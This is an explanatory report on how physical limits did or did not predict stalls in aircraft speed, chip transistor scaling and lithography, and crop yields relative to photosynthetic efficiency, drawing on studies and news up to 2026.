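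Had the speed record kept growing at its 1913–1939 rate, it would have stood near 1,160 km/h in August 1947. The official record that month, set by a jet, was 1,047 km/h, about a tenth lower. Top speed had stayed close to its old trend even though piston aircraft had almost stopped getting faster. The engineers who best understood the propeller limit were building jets, which didn't have that limit. By 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, a jet reconnaissance aircraft, held the record at 3,530 km/h. A forecast based on the propeller limit was therefore good for piston aircraft but useless for aircraft in general.

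The newcomers were partly outsiders, as in electricity generation. Heinkel built airframes and had never made an engine. But *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, Mastrogiorgio and Carignani, 2024) shows that an established firm could move to jet engines. Rolls-Royce, whose Merlin many people still consider the pinnacle of the piston aero engine, later built turbojets, the first turboprop (a gas turbine that turns a propeller) and the first turbofans.

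### Why airliners stayed below Mach 1

In the 1960s, manufacturers around the world assumed that most long-haul flights would soon be supersonic, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). They knew the physics, and military aircraft had already shown that supersonic flight was possible. But long-range airliners remained tubes with swept wings and changed only incrementally over the next half-century, as *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* describes. They cruise at around Mach 0.85, near the speed at which drag begins to climb steeply.

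The cost comes mainly from the lift-to-drag ratio. In level flight lift equals weight, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17 needs one tonne of thrust for every 17 tonnes it weighs. A Boeing 747 manages about that. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that cruised at Mach 2, managed about 7, because a supersonic aircraft makes shock waves for as long as it flies and has to keep paying for them. The standard range equation turns these ratios into fuel:

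range = (H/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

H/g is the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by gravitational acceleration, about 4,400 kilometres for kerosene. L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio, η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful propulsion, and W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise. Jet engines work well at Mach 2, where Concorde's η was around 40%, compared with about a third for the turbofans of its day. The product η × (L/D) was about 2.8 for Concorde and 5.6 for the 747. To cruise 6,000 kilometres, Concorde had to burn fuel equal to about 39% of its weight at the start of the cruise, and the 747 about 22%.

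Concorde also had a narrow cabin with room for about 100 people, and it used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. The British and French governments subsidised it heavily, and a return ticket still cost $7,000, according to Reason. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service. A fatal crash in 2000 drove away many customers, and the last Concordes retired in 2003.

Noise greatly reduced the market for civil supersonic aircraft. The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge on the way down into two sharp jumps in pressure, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. After flight tests in the 1960s caused a public backlash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The FAA's later proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), notes that even then the aim was to protect people from booms, not to prohibit supersonic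 speed itself.

It is hard to say how much of the stall is due to the ban and how much to fuel. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic, on one of the world's richest routes, yet only two airlines operated it for long, which suggests that cost alone would have kept supersonic travel small. But overland routes might have allowed manufacturers to build hundreds of aircraft and spread the development cost across them. Physics made each further increase in speed more expensive but did not prevent airliners from passing Mach 1, and demand depended on whether passengers would pay for the extra speed.

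Aircraft speed complicates the use of headroom as a predictor. The only true ceiling on speed is the speed of light, which is about a million times faster than an airliner, so someone relying on that headroom would have seen no reason to expect a stall. The useful measure was the distance to the speed at which costs rise steeply. Aerodynamicists could calculate this in the 1950s, and a forecaster who combined it with the price of fuel might have made better predictions than the manufacturers did.

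### Supersonic rules in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight by 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom, which could add no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground. Concorde's boom peaked at 1.94 pounds per square foot, about 18 times that limit. The ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule. A separate bill that would require the FAA to permit boomless flights was awaiting Senate action in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

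The proposal relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, and this bends the shock waves upwards. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the shock waves never reach the ground. The startup Boom Supersonic demonstrated this effect, which depends on the weather, with its XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025.

Mach cutoff also limits speed, because in still air the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level. Sound travels at 340 metres per second at the ground and 295 at cruising height, so the maximum is about Mach 1.15. An airliner at that speed would be about a third faster over land than today's airliners but much slower than Concorde, and it would spend the whole flight near the speed at which its drag coefficient peaks.

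NASA is trying to soften the sonic boom instead of avoiding it. Its X-59 research aircraft has a long nose and other features that keep the shock waves from merging. According to NASA (2026), it first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026 and has since reached its intended cruising speed and altitude of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet. AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026) reports that NASA next plans to measure the aircraft's noise and then ask people in selected communities what they think of it.

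The FAA proposal would prohibit booms above its limit, even those softer than Concorde's, and the agency does not expect an international standard for low-boom flight before 2031. It has also not yet set the take-off and landing noise rules that a new supersonic airliner would need. None of the rule changes affects the lift-to-drag ratio, but Boom Supersonic has reported 130 orders and pre-orders, so at least some airlines think the economics may have changed.

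## Chips and atomic dimensions

Aircraft designers knew at what speed their problems would start, because the speed of sound is easy to measure. Chip makers had to estimate several limits at once, and some estimates were much better than others. In 1999 physicists correctly worked out how thin one insulating layer could get. But experts on printing chips had been predicting the end of their main technology since 1977, and it kept improving for decades.

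A transistor is an electrical switch. In the type that nearly all chips use, current flows along a strip of silicon, the channel, between two contacts called the source and the drain. An electrode called the gate lies over the channel, with a thin insulating layer in between. For decades this layer was silicon dioxide, so engineers call it the gate oxide. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel and turns the switch on. With a thinner oxide, the same voltage draws in more electrons and the gate controls the current more firmly.

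A real transistor also leaks some current from source to drain even when the switch is off. Electrons leak through the insulating oxide too, by quantum tunnelling. An electron behaves partly as a wave, which reaches a short way into the oxide, so if the oxide is thin enough the electron may turn up on the other side. Both leaks waste power as heat.

### The minimum transistor of 1972

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated how small a transistor could be. Their argument starts from the depletion regions, zones around the source and the drain that contain almost no mobile charge. If the two zones meet, current flows whatever the gate does. The channel must therefore be at least twice as long as one zone is thick:

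minimum channel length = 2 × √(2ε(V + φ)/(qN))

V is the supply voltage, φ is a built-in voltage of about 1 volt, ε is the permittivity of silicon, q is the charge of an electron, and N is the number of impurity atoms per unit volume. Manufacturers can shorten the channel by adding impurities, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the oxide.

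At 2 volts the formula gave a channel of 240 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The smallest design that Hoeneisen and Mead thought workable ran at 0.7 volts, with an oxide 5 nm thick and a channel of about 150 nm. That was roughly a tenth the size of the smallest devices then made, and would allow 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. At the pace of the time, the industry would reach that size within a decade.

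The industry took about three decades to reach 100 million transistors per square centimetre, and density kept rising after that. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, as an example. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 8 square centimetres, at least a hundred times the density Hoeneisen and Mead thought possible.

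Extrapolating the trend in chip feature size gave a better forecast than reasoning from physical limits. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations*, a 1988 Bell Labs paper, reported that the smallest feature on commercial chips had been shrinking by about 13% a year since 1958 and projected that it would reach 100 nm around 2000. By then manufacturers could make transistors smaller than 100 nm, with gate oxides about 2 nm thick.

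Hoeneisen and Mead claimed a limit only for flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide insulation "as we know them today", but even those transistors passed it. The weak point in their estimate was the 5 nm oxide. They were right that tunnelling grows exponentially as the layer thins, but how much is too much depends on what a designer will tolerate. For the oxides they considered usable, they cited a leakage of about 10⁻¹⁰ amperes per square centimetre in a strong field. In 1999 Bell Labs researchers had a transistor that still switched even though its oxide leaked 10 amperes per square centimetre, a hundred billion times as much. That was too much leakage for a commercial chip.

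### How few atoms can insulate

Those researchers wanted to know how much thinner the oxide could get. The semiconductor industry's roadmap, a joint plan of what future chips would need, called for an oxide that performed like 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide. *The End of the Roadmap for Silicon Dioxide* (1999) explains that this made the question urgent, because nobody had identified a suitable replacement material.

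The Bell Labs team sent a beam of electrons less than half a nanometre wide through a thin slice of the gate and measured the energy the electrons lost at each point, which shows how the atoms there are bonded. In an oxide five silicon atoms thick, at least two of the five lie at the boundary with the silicon, where the material does not behave like ordinary glass. Electron waves from the silicon fade exponentially inside the oxide. The team considered the oxide a satisfactory barrier when it was six times as thick as the distance over which the waves fade, which gave a minimum thickness of 0.7 nm, or about four silicon atoms. The slight roughness of real boundaries raised the practical minimum to 1.2 nm.

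Leakage rises steeply as the oxide gets thinner. An oxide nominally 1.8 nm thick leaked 10⁻⁵ amperes per square centimetre, and one nominally 1 nm thick leaked about a million times as much.

Production oxides were near 2 nm thick, so manufacturers could thin them by a factor of about 1.7 before reaching the practical minimum. Intel reached 1.2 nm in the chips it launched around 2004 and stayed there in the next generation, two years later. A forecaster who relied on the 1999 measurements would have predicted the thickness at which thinning stalled to within the width of an atom. In 1998, Intel's own engineers expected leakage to end conventional scaling with the chips of 2002, which was only about one generation too early.

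The way round the limit came from the formula for a capacitor:

capacitance per unit area = κε₀/t

Here t is the thickness of the insulator, ε₀ is a constant of nature and κ measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. The gate needs a high capacitance, and tunnelling depends mainly on t. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide has a κ of about 20, so a film of hafnium oxide can be several times thicker and give the gate the same control. Engineers express this as an equivalent oxide thickness, t × 3.9/κ, which is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same capacitance.

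In 2003 Intel reported an experimental insulating film that was 3 nm thick but electrically equivalent to 0.75 nm of silicon dioxide. It had 60% more capacitance than Intel's 1.2 nm silicon dioxide layer and leaked less than a hundredth as much. Intel put a hafnium-based insulator into production in 2007. Physical thickness had stalled at 1.2 nm, but it increased with the new material, while the equivalent thickness fell to about 1.0 nm and to about 0.9 nm two years later.

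Few people could have counted on this in 1999. Early hafnium films crystallised easily and were full of defects. They also tended to react with the silicon and form a layer of ordinary oxide underneath. The Bell Labs team calculated that the new material would bring no gain if this layer was thicker than 1.3 nm. Manufacturers made it much thinner but never eliminated it, which is one reason the equivalent thickness has improved so little since about 2009. Later gains in the gate's control of the channel came mostly from changing the transistor's shape. Intel began selling chips with the gate wrapped around three sides of the channel in 2012, and Samsung started producing transistors with the gate on all four sides in 2022.

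Physicists knew beforehand how thin silicon dioxide could get, the thinning trend stopped at that limit, and more spending could not have taken it much further. Engineers worked around the limit within about three years by using a new material, but this extended the electrical trend by only about a quarter.

### Voltage and clock speed

A processor works in steps set by a clock, and for decades each generation of smaller transistors allowed a faster clock. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained that manufacturers could do this without overheating the chip if they reduced every dimension and the voltage by the same factor.

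If a transistor's dimensions and voltage both shrink by a factor of 1.4, which is about one generation, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and voltage squared by a factor of 2, so each switch uses 1/2.8 as much energy. Power per unit area is multiplied by 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1, so the chip gets no hotter.

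These rules only work if the voltage keeps falling, and heat prevents that. Electrons in the source have a range of energies because they are warm. A transistor that is off holds them back with an energy barrier, but the most energetic ones still get over it. The number that do falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so cutting the leakage by a factor of ten takes a voltage of at least

(kT/q) × ln 10

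where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 60 millivolts. It is a ceiling on how sharply a transistor can switch off, and it applies to any material as long as the electrons have to climb over a barrier. According to All About Circuits' *Nanoscale SCE*, transistors with short channels do worse and need 80–100 millivolts.

The threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, therefore cannot shrink along with everything else. Taur (2002) gives the power that a chip loses to source-to-drain leakage on standby:

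standby power = W × V × I₀ × e^(−qVₜ/mkT)

W is the total width of all the transistors that are off, V the supply voltage, I₀ the current per unit of width at the threshold, and Vₜ the threshold voltage. The factor m, slightly above 1, allows for the gate's imperfect control. Suppose a chip has 100 metres of switched-off transistor width, a 1-volt supply and an I₀ of 10 microamperes per micrometre, and its leakage falls tenfold for every 100 millivolts added to the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the chip wastes 1 watt. At 0.2 volts it wastes 10 watts, and at 0.1 volts it wastes 100 watts, as much as a desktop processor might normally use.

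Designers could not lower the supply voltage much without lowering the threshold too, because a transistor whose supply is barely above its threshold switches slowly. Supply voltages levelled off at around 1 volt. At a constant voltage, the same shrink by 1.4 cuts the energy per switch by only 1.4, and power per unit area doubles with every generation. Keeping the clock at its old speed avoids part of that increase, so designers largely stopped raising it.

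The clock speed of Intel's Pentium 4 rose from 1.5 gigahertz in late 2000 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version that autumn and didn't release a desktop processor with a base speed of 4 gigahertz until 2014. The plateau in desktop processors had begun by 2005, although The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the halt to 2007, the year of the new gate insulator.

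The chip industry's official roadmap did not predict the stall in clock speeds. The 2001 edition projected on-chip speeds of 4.0 gigahertz for 2004, which was nearly right, 6.7 for 2007, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. The 2003 edition raised the 2007 figure to 9.3. Ordinary desktop processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4 gigahertz, about a seventh of the 2001 projection.

The physics was available when these projections were written. Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that leakage below the threshold voltage would not scale with the rest of the transistor. In 1995 he and two colleagues published scaling guidelines for the years up to 2004, and they expected leakage to stay fairly manageable until then. Clock speeds stopped rising at about that time. The roadmap projected the old trend for another decade, so in this case people who took the limit seriously forecast better than people who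 extrapolated.

Some warnings about leakage were too pessimistic, however. Ho and colleagues report that leakage rose from about 0.01% of the power used for switching in chips with 1,000 nm features to about 10% at 100 nm. Roadmap projections from the early 2000s showed leakage dominating a chip's power by the end of that decade, but studies in 2013 and 2014 found that switching still used most of the power, and one put leakage below 2%. Designers had limited leakage partly by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, which is also why they could not keep raising clock speeds.

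The 60-millivolt limit does not itself cap clock speed. Enthusiasts have run ordinary processors at just over 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. To predict the stall in clock speed, a forecaster in 2001 needed to combine the 60-millivolt limit with how much heat a desktop fan can remove, much as the useful limit for airliners combined aerodynamics with the price of fuel. Manufacturers meanwhile used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This kept total computing power growing, but it helped far less with tasks that must run one step at a time.

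### The repeated death of optical lithography

Manufacturers print circuits with light, a process called optical lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project the circuit pattern onto it through a lens. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines why experts kept wrongly predicting the end of this technology. Henderson studied the companies that build the projection machines and interviewed more than a hundred people.

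The experts started from a sound formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the resist and the rest of the process. In 1977 the experts put k₁ at 1.0 and the aperture at no more than about 0.167, and they thought wavelengths below about 240 nm would be impractical. Together, these values gave a resolution limit of 1,440 nm.

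They also had a reason for thinking that a bigger lens would not help. The image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the wafer, the depth of focus, which is equal to

k₂ × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

with k₂ at about 0.5. Chip makers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature. If you set one formula equal to three times the other, the wavelength cancels out and the aperture has to be 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The lenses of the day had already reached it.

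Each number in the calculation later changed. The aperture of 0.167 came from machines that used curved mirrors. Machines with glass lenses, introduced in 1978, could reach much higher apertures, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon then designed lenses that Western experts had considered impossible. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

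| Assumptions | Wavelength | k₁ | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources of 1977 | 436 nm | 1.0 | 0.167 | 2,600 nm |
| Shortest practical wavelength, as seen in 1977 | 240 nm | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1,440 nm |
| Less depth of focus, bigger lens | 240 nm | 1.0 | 0.50 | 480 nm |
| Laboratory resists as well | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.50 | 240 nm |
| Laser light, with water under the lens (from about 2007) | 193 nm | 0.28 | 1.35 | 40 nm |

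By 1994 the experts had moved their estimate of optical lithography's limit to about 200 nm and expected a successor within three or four years. Optical lithography passed that limit too. IBM alone had by then spent over a billion dollars on printing with X-rays. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1,000–1,500 nm, but optical machines kept improving, so later X-ray machines had to reach 100 nm to be worth buying.

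The formula was right throughout, and it contains a real ceiling. For repeating lines printed in one exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, so 193 nm light with water under the lens cannot print lines narrower than about 36 nm. Manufacturers came close to this width, then split each pattern over several exposures to print finer lines. Large-scale production with a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm, began only around 2019, some 42 years after experts first confidently announced the limit.

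In Henderson's view, the industry had confused "levels of current performance" with absolute limits. Years of small improvements to one design had led engineers to treat the lens, the resist and the customer's habits as fixed. She was arguing partly against Foster and Constant, who thought that physics could show where a technology would end. She points out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have given a seemingly convincing explanation based on the wavelength of light. Her warning fairly applies to Constant's account of the propeller. Her own case has the opposite weakness, because she chose a technology whose predicted limits had turned out to be wrong.

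The 1999 oxide forecast held up better than the lithography forecast because it relied on fewer assumptions. The Bell Labs team measured how far electron waves reach into one material, a distance that no customer or supplier could change. The lithography forecast combined a physical formula with two guesses about what engineers would be able to do.

### Transistors in 2025 and 2026

No part of a transistor has to measure 2 nm for a manufacturer to call the product a "2-nanometre chip". Such names once followed real dimensions fairly closely, but companies kept reducing the number after the dimensions stopped shrinking as fast. Read literally, the name implies that transistors are now a few atoms across, since the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nm and a part 2 nm wide would span fewer than four repeats.

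Gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is a more useful measure. Intel's 18A process, which went into volume production in 2025, is named for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, but its gate pitch is 50 nm, or about 92 repeats of the silicon crystal lattice. Intel's "45-nanometre" process of 2007 had a gate pitch of 160 nm. Over those 18 years, the number in the name fell by a factor of 25 and the gate pitch by a factor of 3.2.

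The 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap, now called the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, projects only a little more shrinking:

| Year | Name of the generation | Projected gate pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 nm | 48 nm |
| 2025 | 2 nm | 45 nm |
| 2028 | 1.5 nm | 42 nm |
| 2031 | 1.0 nm equivalent | 40 nm |
| 2034 | 0.7 nm equivalent | 38 nm |
| 2037 | 0.5 nm equivalent | 38 nm |

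By 2037 the length in the node name would be smaller than one repeat of the silicon crystal, but the gates would still be 70 repeats apart. Taking the names literally would therefore wrongly suggest that chips will run out of atoms in the 2030s. Comparing the 50 nm gate pitch with the crystal repeat would overstate the room left, because it implies a possible 92-fold reduction, while the further reduction projected in the roadmap is only about 1.3-fold.

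The pitch has to fit a gate, a metal contact and insulation between them, and each of these starts to work poorly long before it is one atom wide. The roadmap shows gate length levelling off at about 12 nm, because the drain starts to interfere with the gate's control of the channel when gates are much shorter. The silicon sheets that form the channel in the newest transistors are about 5 nm thick, or about nine repeats of silicon's crystal lattice.

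James Meindl of Georgia Tech estimated, in an undated report carried by SpaceNews, that a chip with a trillion transistors would require channels about 10 nm long and 3 nm thick, with oxides about 1 nm thick. Equivalent oxide thickness has already reached his estimate, and the other two dimensions are within a factor of two of it. Meindl was commenting on the roadmap's "red brick wall", the entries its editors print in red because nobody yet knows how to manufacture them. He thought the wall was serious, but added that the industry had "always needed clever inventions that couldn't be predicted".

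The roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack transistors in two layers from 2031, four from 2034 and six from 2037, so that the number per square centimetre can keep rising after the spacing between gates stops shrinking. Stacking does not make heat easier to remove, and the layers would have to share the chip's cooling.

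## Crop yields and photosynthetic efficiency

The chemistry of photosynthesis largely determines the maximum efficiency with which food crops can convert sunlight into food. They reach only a third to a half of that maximum, so they are further from their ceiling than steam plants were when steam plant efficiency stalled in 1960. Yet during the 1990s, wheat yields stopped rising in much of northwest Europe, as did rice yields in China. The explanation depends partly on which ceiling is used, because yield is the product of several factors, each with its own ceiling.

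### Yield as a product

Plant scientists write the yield of a healthy, well-managed crop as

yield = usable sunlight × share intercepted × share converted × share harvested

Usable sunlight is the light that reaches the field during the growing season at wavelengths that plants can use, 400–700 nm. Leaves intercept part of it, the plant converts part of that into biomass, and the farmer harvests part of the biomass. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, give figures for soybeans grown in Illinois in 2002. Each square metre received 620 megajoules of usable light. The leaves intercepted 89% of it, the plants turned 3.2% of the intercepted energy into biomass, and 60% of the energy in the biomass was in the beans:

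620 × 0.89 × 0.032 × 0.60 = 10.6 megajoules per square metre

This is about 4.6 tonnes of beans per hectare.

The share of light intercepted cannot exceed 100%, so in this crop it can rise by a factor of at most 1.12. The practical limit is lower because the soil is partly bare from sowing until the leaves cover it.

The harvested share of a soybean plant cannot exceed 100%, and raising it from 60% to that limit would multiply the yield by 1.67. But the plant needs stems, leaves and roots to produce beans, and it cannot move the material in its cell walls into the seed. Zhu and colleagues therefore see little or no prospect of raising the share above 60%, and report similar findings for maize, wheat and rice.

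The amount of sunlight a crop receives depends on where it grows and how long the season lasts. Miscanthus, a tall grass grown for energy, produces 60% more biomass than maize in the American Midwest, although it converts light about equally well. Its leaves cover the ground four weeks earlier in spring and stay green four weeks longer. A grain crop could gain in the same way if breeders made it hardier and it had enough water.

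That leaves the share converted, which has much more room.

### The photosynthesis energy budget

Zhu, Long and Ort (2008), in *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy into biomass?*, tracked the energy of sunlight through each step of photosynthesis in the two main types of crop. The first product of photosynthesis has three carbon atoms in C3 plants, such as wheat, rice and soybeans, and four in C4 plants, such as maize, sorghum and sugar cane. The calculated maximum efficiency was 4.6% for C3 plants and 6% for C4 plants, at 30 °C and the carbon dioxide level of the time. The table uses their slightly revised energy budget from 2010, which gives the same totals.

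| After this loss | Energy left, C3 | Energy left, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the leaf | 100% | 100% |
| Light outside the usable wavelengths | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Light reflected or passing through the leaf | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Surplus energy of bluer light | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Conversion into carbohydrate | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Photorespiration | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Respiration | 4.6% | 6.0% |

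About half the energy in sunlight lies outside the wavelengths that plants can use for photosynthesis, which is the first and largest loss. Leaves also absorb green light poorly. A photon (a particle of light) at the blue end of the usable range carries 75% more energy than one at the red end but drives no more photosynthesis, and the surplus turns into heat.

A C3 plant then needs at least eight photons to convert one molecule of carbon dioxide into carbohydrate. Eight moles of red photons carry about 1,400 kilojoules, and the carbohydrate they produce stores 477 kilojoules, or 34% of that energy. This step therefore reduces the remaining energy from 37.2% to 12.6%. C4 plants need at least twelve photons, so they keep only about 23% of the energy at this step.

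C4 plants use the extra four photons to limit photorespiration, which begins when rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, reacts with oxygen instead. The plant has to use energy to recycle the toxic product, and at 30 °C a C3 plant loses about half of its remaining energy this way. C4 plants largely prevent the reaction by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme. Finally, all plants burn some of their carbohydrate to grow and maintain their cells.

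Some of these losses are more fixed than others. The need for eight photons follows from reactions that C3 plants share, but photorespiration depends on temperature and the composition of the air. C3 plants lose less to it in cooler conditions, and the C4 advantage disappears as carbon dioxide approaches 700 parts per million. Crops use between 30% and 60% of what they produce for respiration. Zhu and colleagues assumed 30% because they judged it the lowest share a plant could manage without harm to its growth.

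The 4.6% ceiling therefore depends on photorespiration, much as the 64% ceiling for steam depends on a temperature of 565 °C. A C3 plant with no photorespiration and the same proportional loss to respiration could reach 12.6% × 0.7, or about 8.8%.

### How far crops are from the maximum

Field researchers often count only the wavelengths plants can use, which roughly doubles every efficiency percentage and raises the maximum to 9.4% for C3 plants and 12.3% for C4 plants. Comparing a field measurement calculated this way with the 4.6% or 6% maximum for all sunlight would make the crop look far closer to its ceiling than it is.

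*Improving crop yield potential*, a 2022 review, puts current crops under favourable conditions at about 2% of all sunlight for C3 and 3% for C4. With the soybean and miscanthus measurements, this gives:

| Crop | Measured efficiency | Maximum on the same basis | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans, Illinois, 2002 | 3.2% of usable light | 9.4% | 2.9 |
| C3 crops, favourable conditions | 2% of all sunlight | 4.6% | 2.3 |
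| C4 crops, favourable conditions | 3% of all sunlight | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| Miscanthus, season average | 7.8% of usable light | 12.3% | 1.6 |

The miscanthus result came from a field at 52° north, about the latitude of Amsterdam. A wild grass from the Amazon has matched that result. Plants can therefore get fairly close to the C4 maximum outdoors, though food crops have not.

Much of the shortfall arises because leaves receive more light than they can use. A leaf works near its theoretical efficiency in dim light, up to about a tenth of full sunlight. At half of full sunlight it may use only a quarter of the photons it absorbs, and in full sunlight less than a tenth. The top leaves of a crop waste most of the light they receive while the leaves below sit in shade. More upright leaves would help by letting some of that light reach the lower leaves.

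### What the Green Revolution changed

In the Green Revolution, which began in the 1960s, farmers in many countries adopted new varieties of wheat and rice and used much more fertiliser and irrigation. The new varieties carried genes that shortened the stem. A short plant puts less of its biomass into straw and more into grain, and it is less likely to fall over in wind and rain. Breeders also developed crops that covered the ground faster.

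Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the rise in yield potential over those fifty years to increases in the share of sunlight that crops intercept and the share of their biomass that is harvested. According to the barley review *Barley's Second Spring as a Model Organism for Chloroplast Research*, none of the Green Revolution's large gains came directly from altering photosynthesis.

The gains had therefore come from the two factors with the least room for improvement. A forecaster who looked at each factor separately around 1990 would have had good reason to expect a slowdown, even though yields were far below the photosynthetic maximum. Breeders had nearly used up the methods behind the trend, and nobody had yet shown how to improve the remaining factor. Multiplying together the room for improvement in all the factors would have given a possible tripling of yields, which might have led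 a forecaster to expect the trend to continue.

### The evidence for yield plateaus

Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, looked for plateaus in yield records from 1965 to 2010. They had 36 combinations of crop and region, which covered 84% of the world's rice, 56% of its wheat and 71% of its maize. To each record they fitted six shapes:

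- a straight line
- a line that rises to an upper plateau
- a flat stretch followed by a rise
- two lines with different slopes
- a curve that gradually levels off
- exponential growth

They then selected the shape with the smallest errors that also passed a set of statistical checks.

Straight lines, with or without a break, fit every record adequately. Even without a plateau, a yield that rises in a straight line grows by a smaller percentage each year. Rice yields in India rose by 45 kilograms per hectare each year throughout the period, so their annual growth fell from 2.9% in 1970 to 1.3% in 2010, even though yields were still low.

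Yields reached an upper plateau in 14 of the 36 yield records. Including records in which growth slowed abruptly, the share was 44%, and the areas covered by these records produced 31% of the world's rice, wheat and maize. Grassini and colleagues suggest that yields in the most productive regions were approaching a biophysical ceiling, by which they mean the crop's yield potential in that climate. This ceiling is much lower than the photosynthetic maximum.

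They also report that no record returned to its earlier trend after a significant plateau. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the six shapes allows for growth, a pause and then more growth. Some of the plateaus were also recent. The one for French maize rested on seven years of data after the break. *Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France* (Schauberger and colleagues, 2018), which used data up to 2016, lists maize among the crops that had not stagnated.

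*Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* found a plateau in German farm wheat yields from 1999. With two more harvests in the data, a plateau no longer fitted significantly better than a straight line.

### Where a ceiling explains the plateau

Rice in East Asia is probably the best evidence for a yield ceiling. Average Chinese rice yields rose from 5.4 to 6.4 tonnes per hectare between 1987 and 1997, then showed no clear increase over the next ten years, even though China tripled its spending on agricultural research between 1981 and 2000. One would expect yields near a ceiling to stop responding to research spending, but this spending covered all of agriculture, and the remaining problems may simply have become harder.

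Rice yields in California have a similar record, at about 9 tonnes per hectare. One published projection assumed that they would grow by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2050, reaching about 15 tonnes, although they had not increased since 1990. A forecaster who had considered the maximum possible yield of a Californian rice field would at least have questioned the 15-tonne figure.

Maize in East Africa is also one of the 14 plateaus, but a physical ceiling can't explain it. Africa has 15% of the world's maize area but grows less than 5% of the crop, so its average yield is under a third of the world average. Farmers there often lack fertiliser, credit and access to markets, so the plateau isn't evidence of how much maize the land could produce.

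European wheat is harder to classify because its yields are high enough to make a ceiling plausible, but several studies suggest other causes for the stagnation. In *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, Brisson and colleagues (2010) compared French farm statistics with variety trials and climate-driven crop models. They found that breeders were still improving wheat as fast as before, but that from 1990 heat during grain filling and drought during stem growth cancelled part of the gain. Changes in farming may also have contributed from 2000, as farmers had replaced peas and other legumes in their rotations with oilseed rape and, to a lesser extent, cut back on nitrogen fertiliser.

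*A study of genetic progress due to selection reveals a negative effect* shows that varieties in French trials had improved steadily since the 1970s, by 0.065 to 0.137 tonnes per hectare a year under intensive farming, even though yields in the breeders' own trials had flattened. The improvement became visible after the researchers removed the effect of each year's weather, which old and new varieties share. Without that correction, the real plateau in yields could easily be mistaken for a stall in breeding.

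In *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, Silva, Rijk and colleagues (2026) attribute the plateau in Dutch wheat yields to crop management. National farm yields have stayed near 8.7 tonnes per hectare since 1997, while yields in official trials rose from about 8 tonnes in 1972 to 12 tonnes after 2010. A crop model run with one modern variety and each year's actual weather indicated that the changing climate had helped Dutch wheat, partly because plants grow better with more carbon dioxide.

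Wheat fields in Flevoland, one of the best farming regions in the Netherlands, averaged 8.5 tonnes per hectare against a potential of 11.4, about 1.3 times as much. Shortages of water and nitrogen accounted for only a small part of the gap. Silva and colleagues blame other aspects of management. Dutch farmers earn more from root and tuber crops and grow wheat between them, so they often sow it late, in soil that heavy machinery has compacted.

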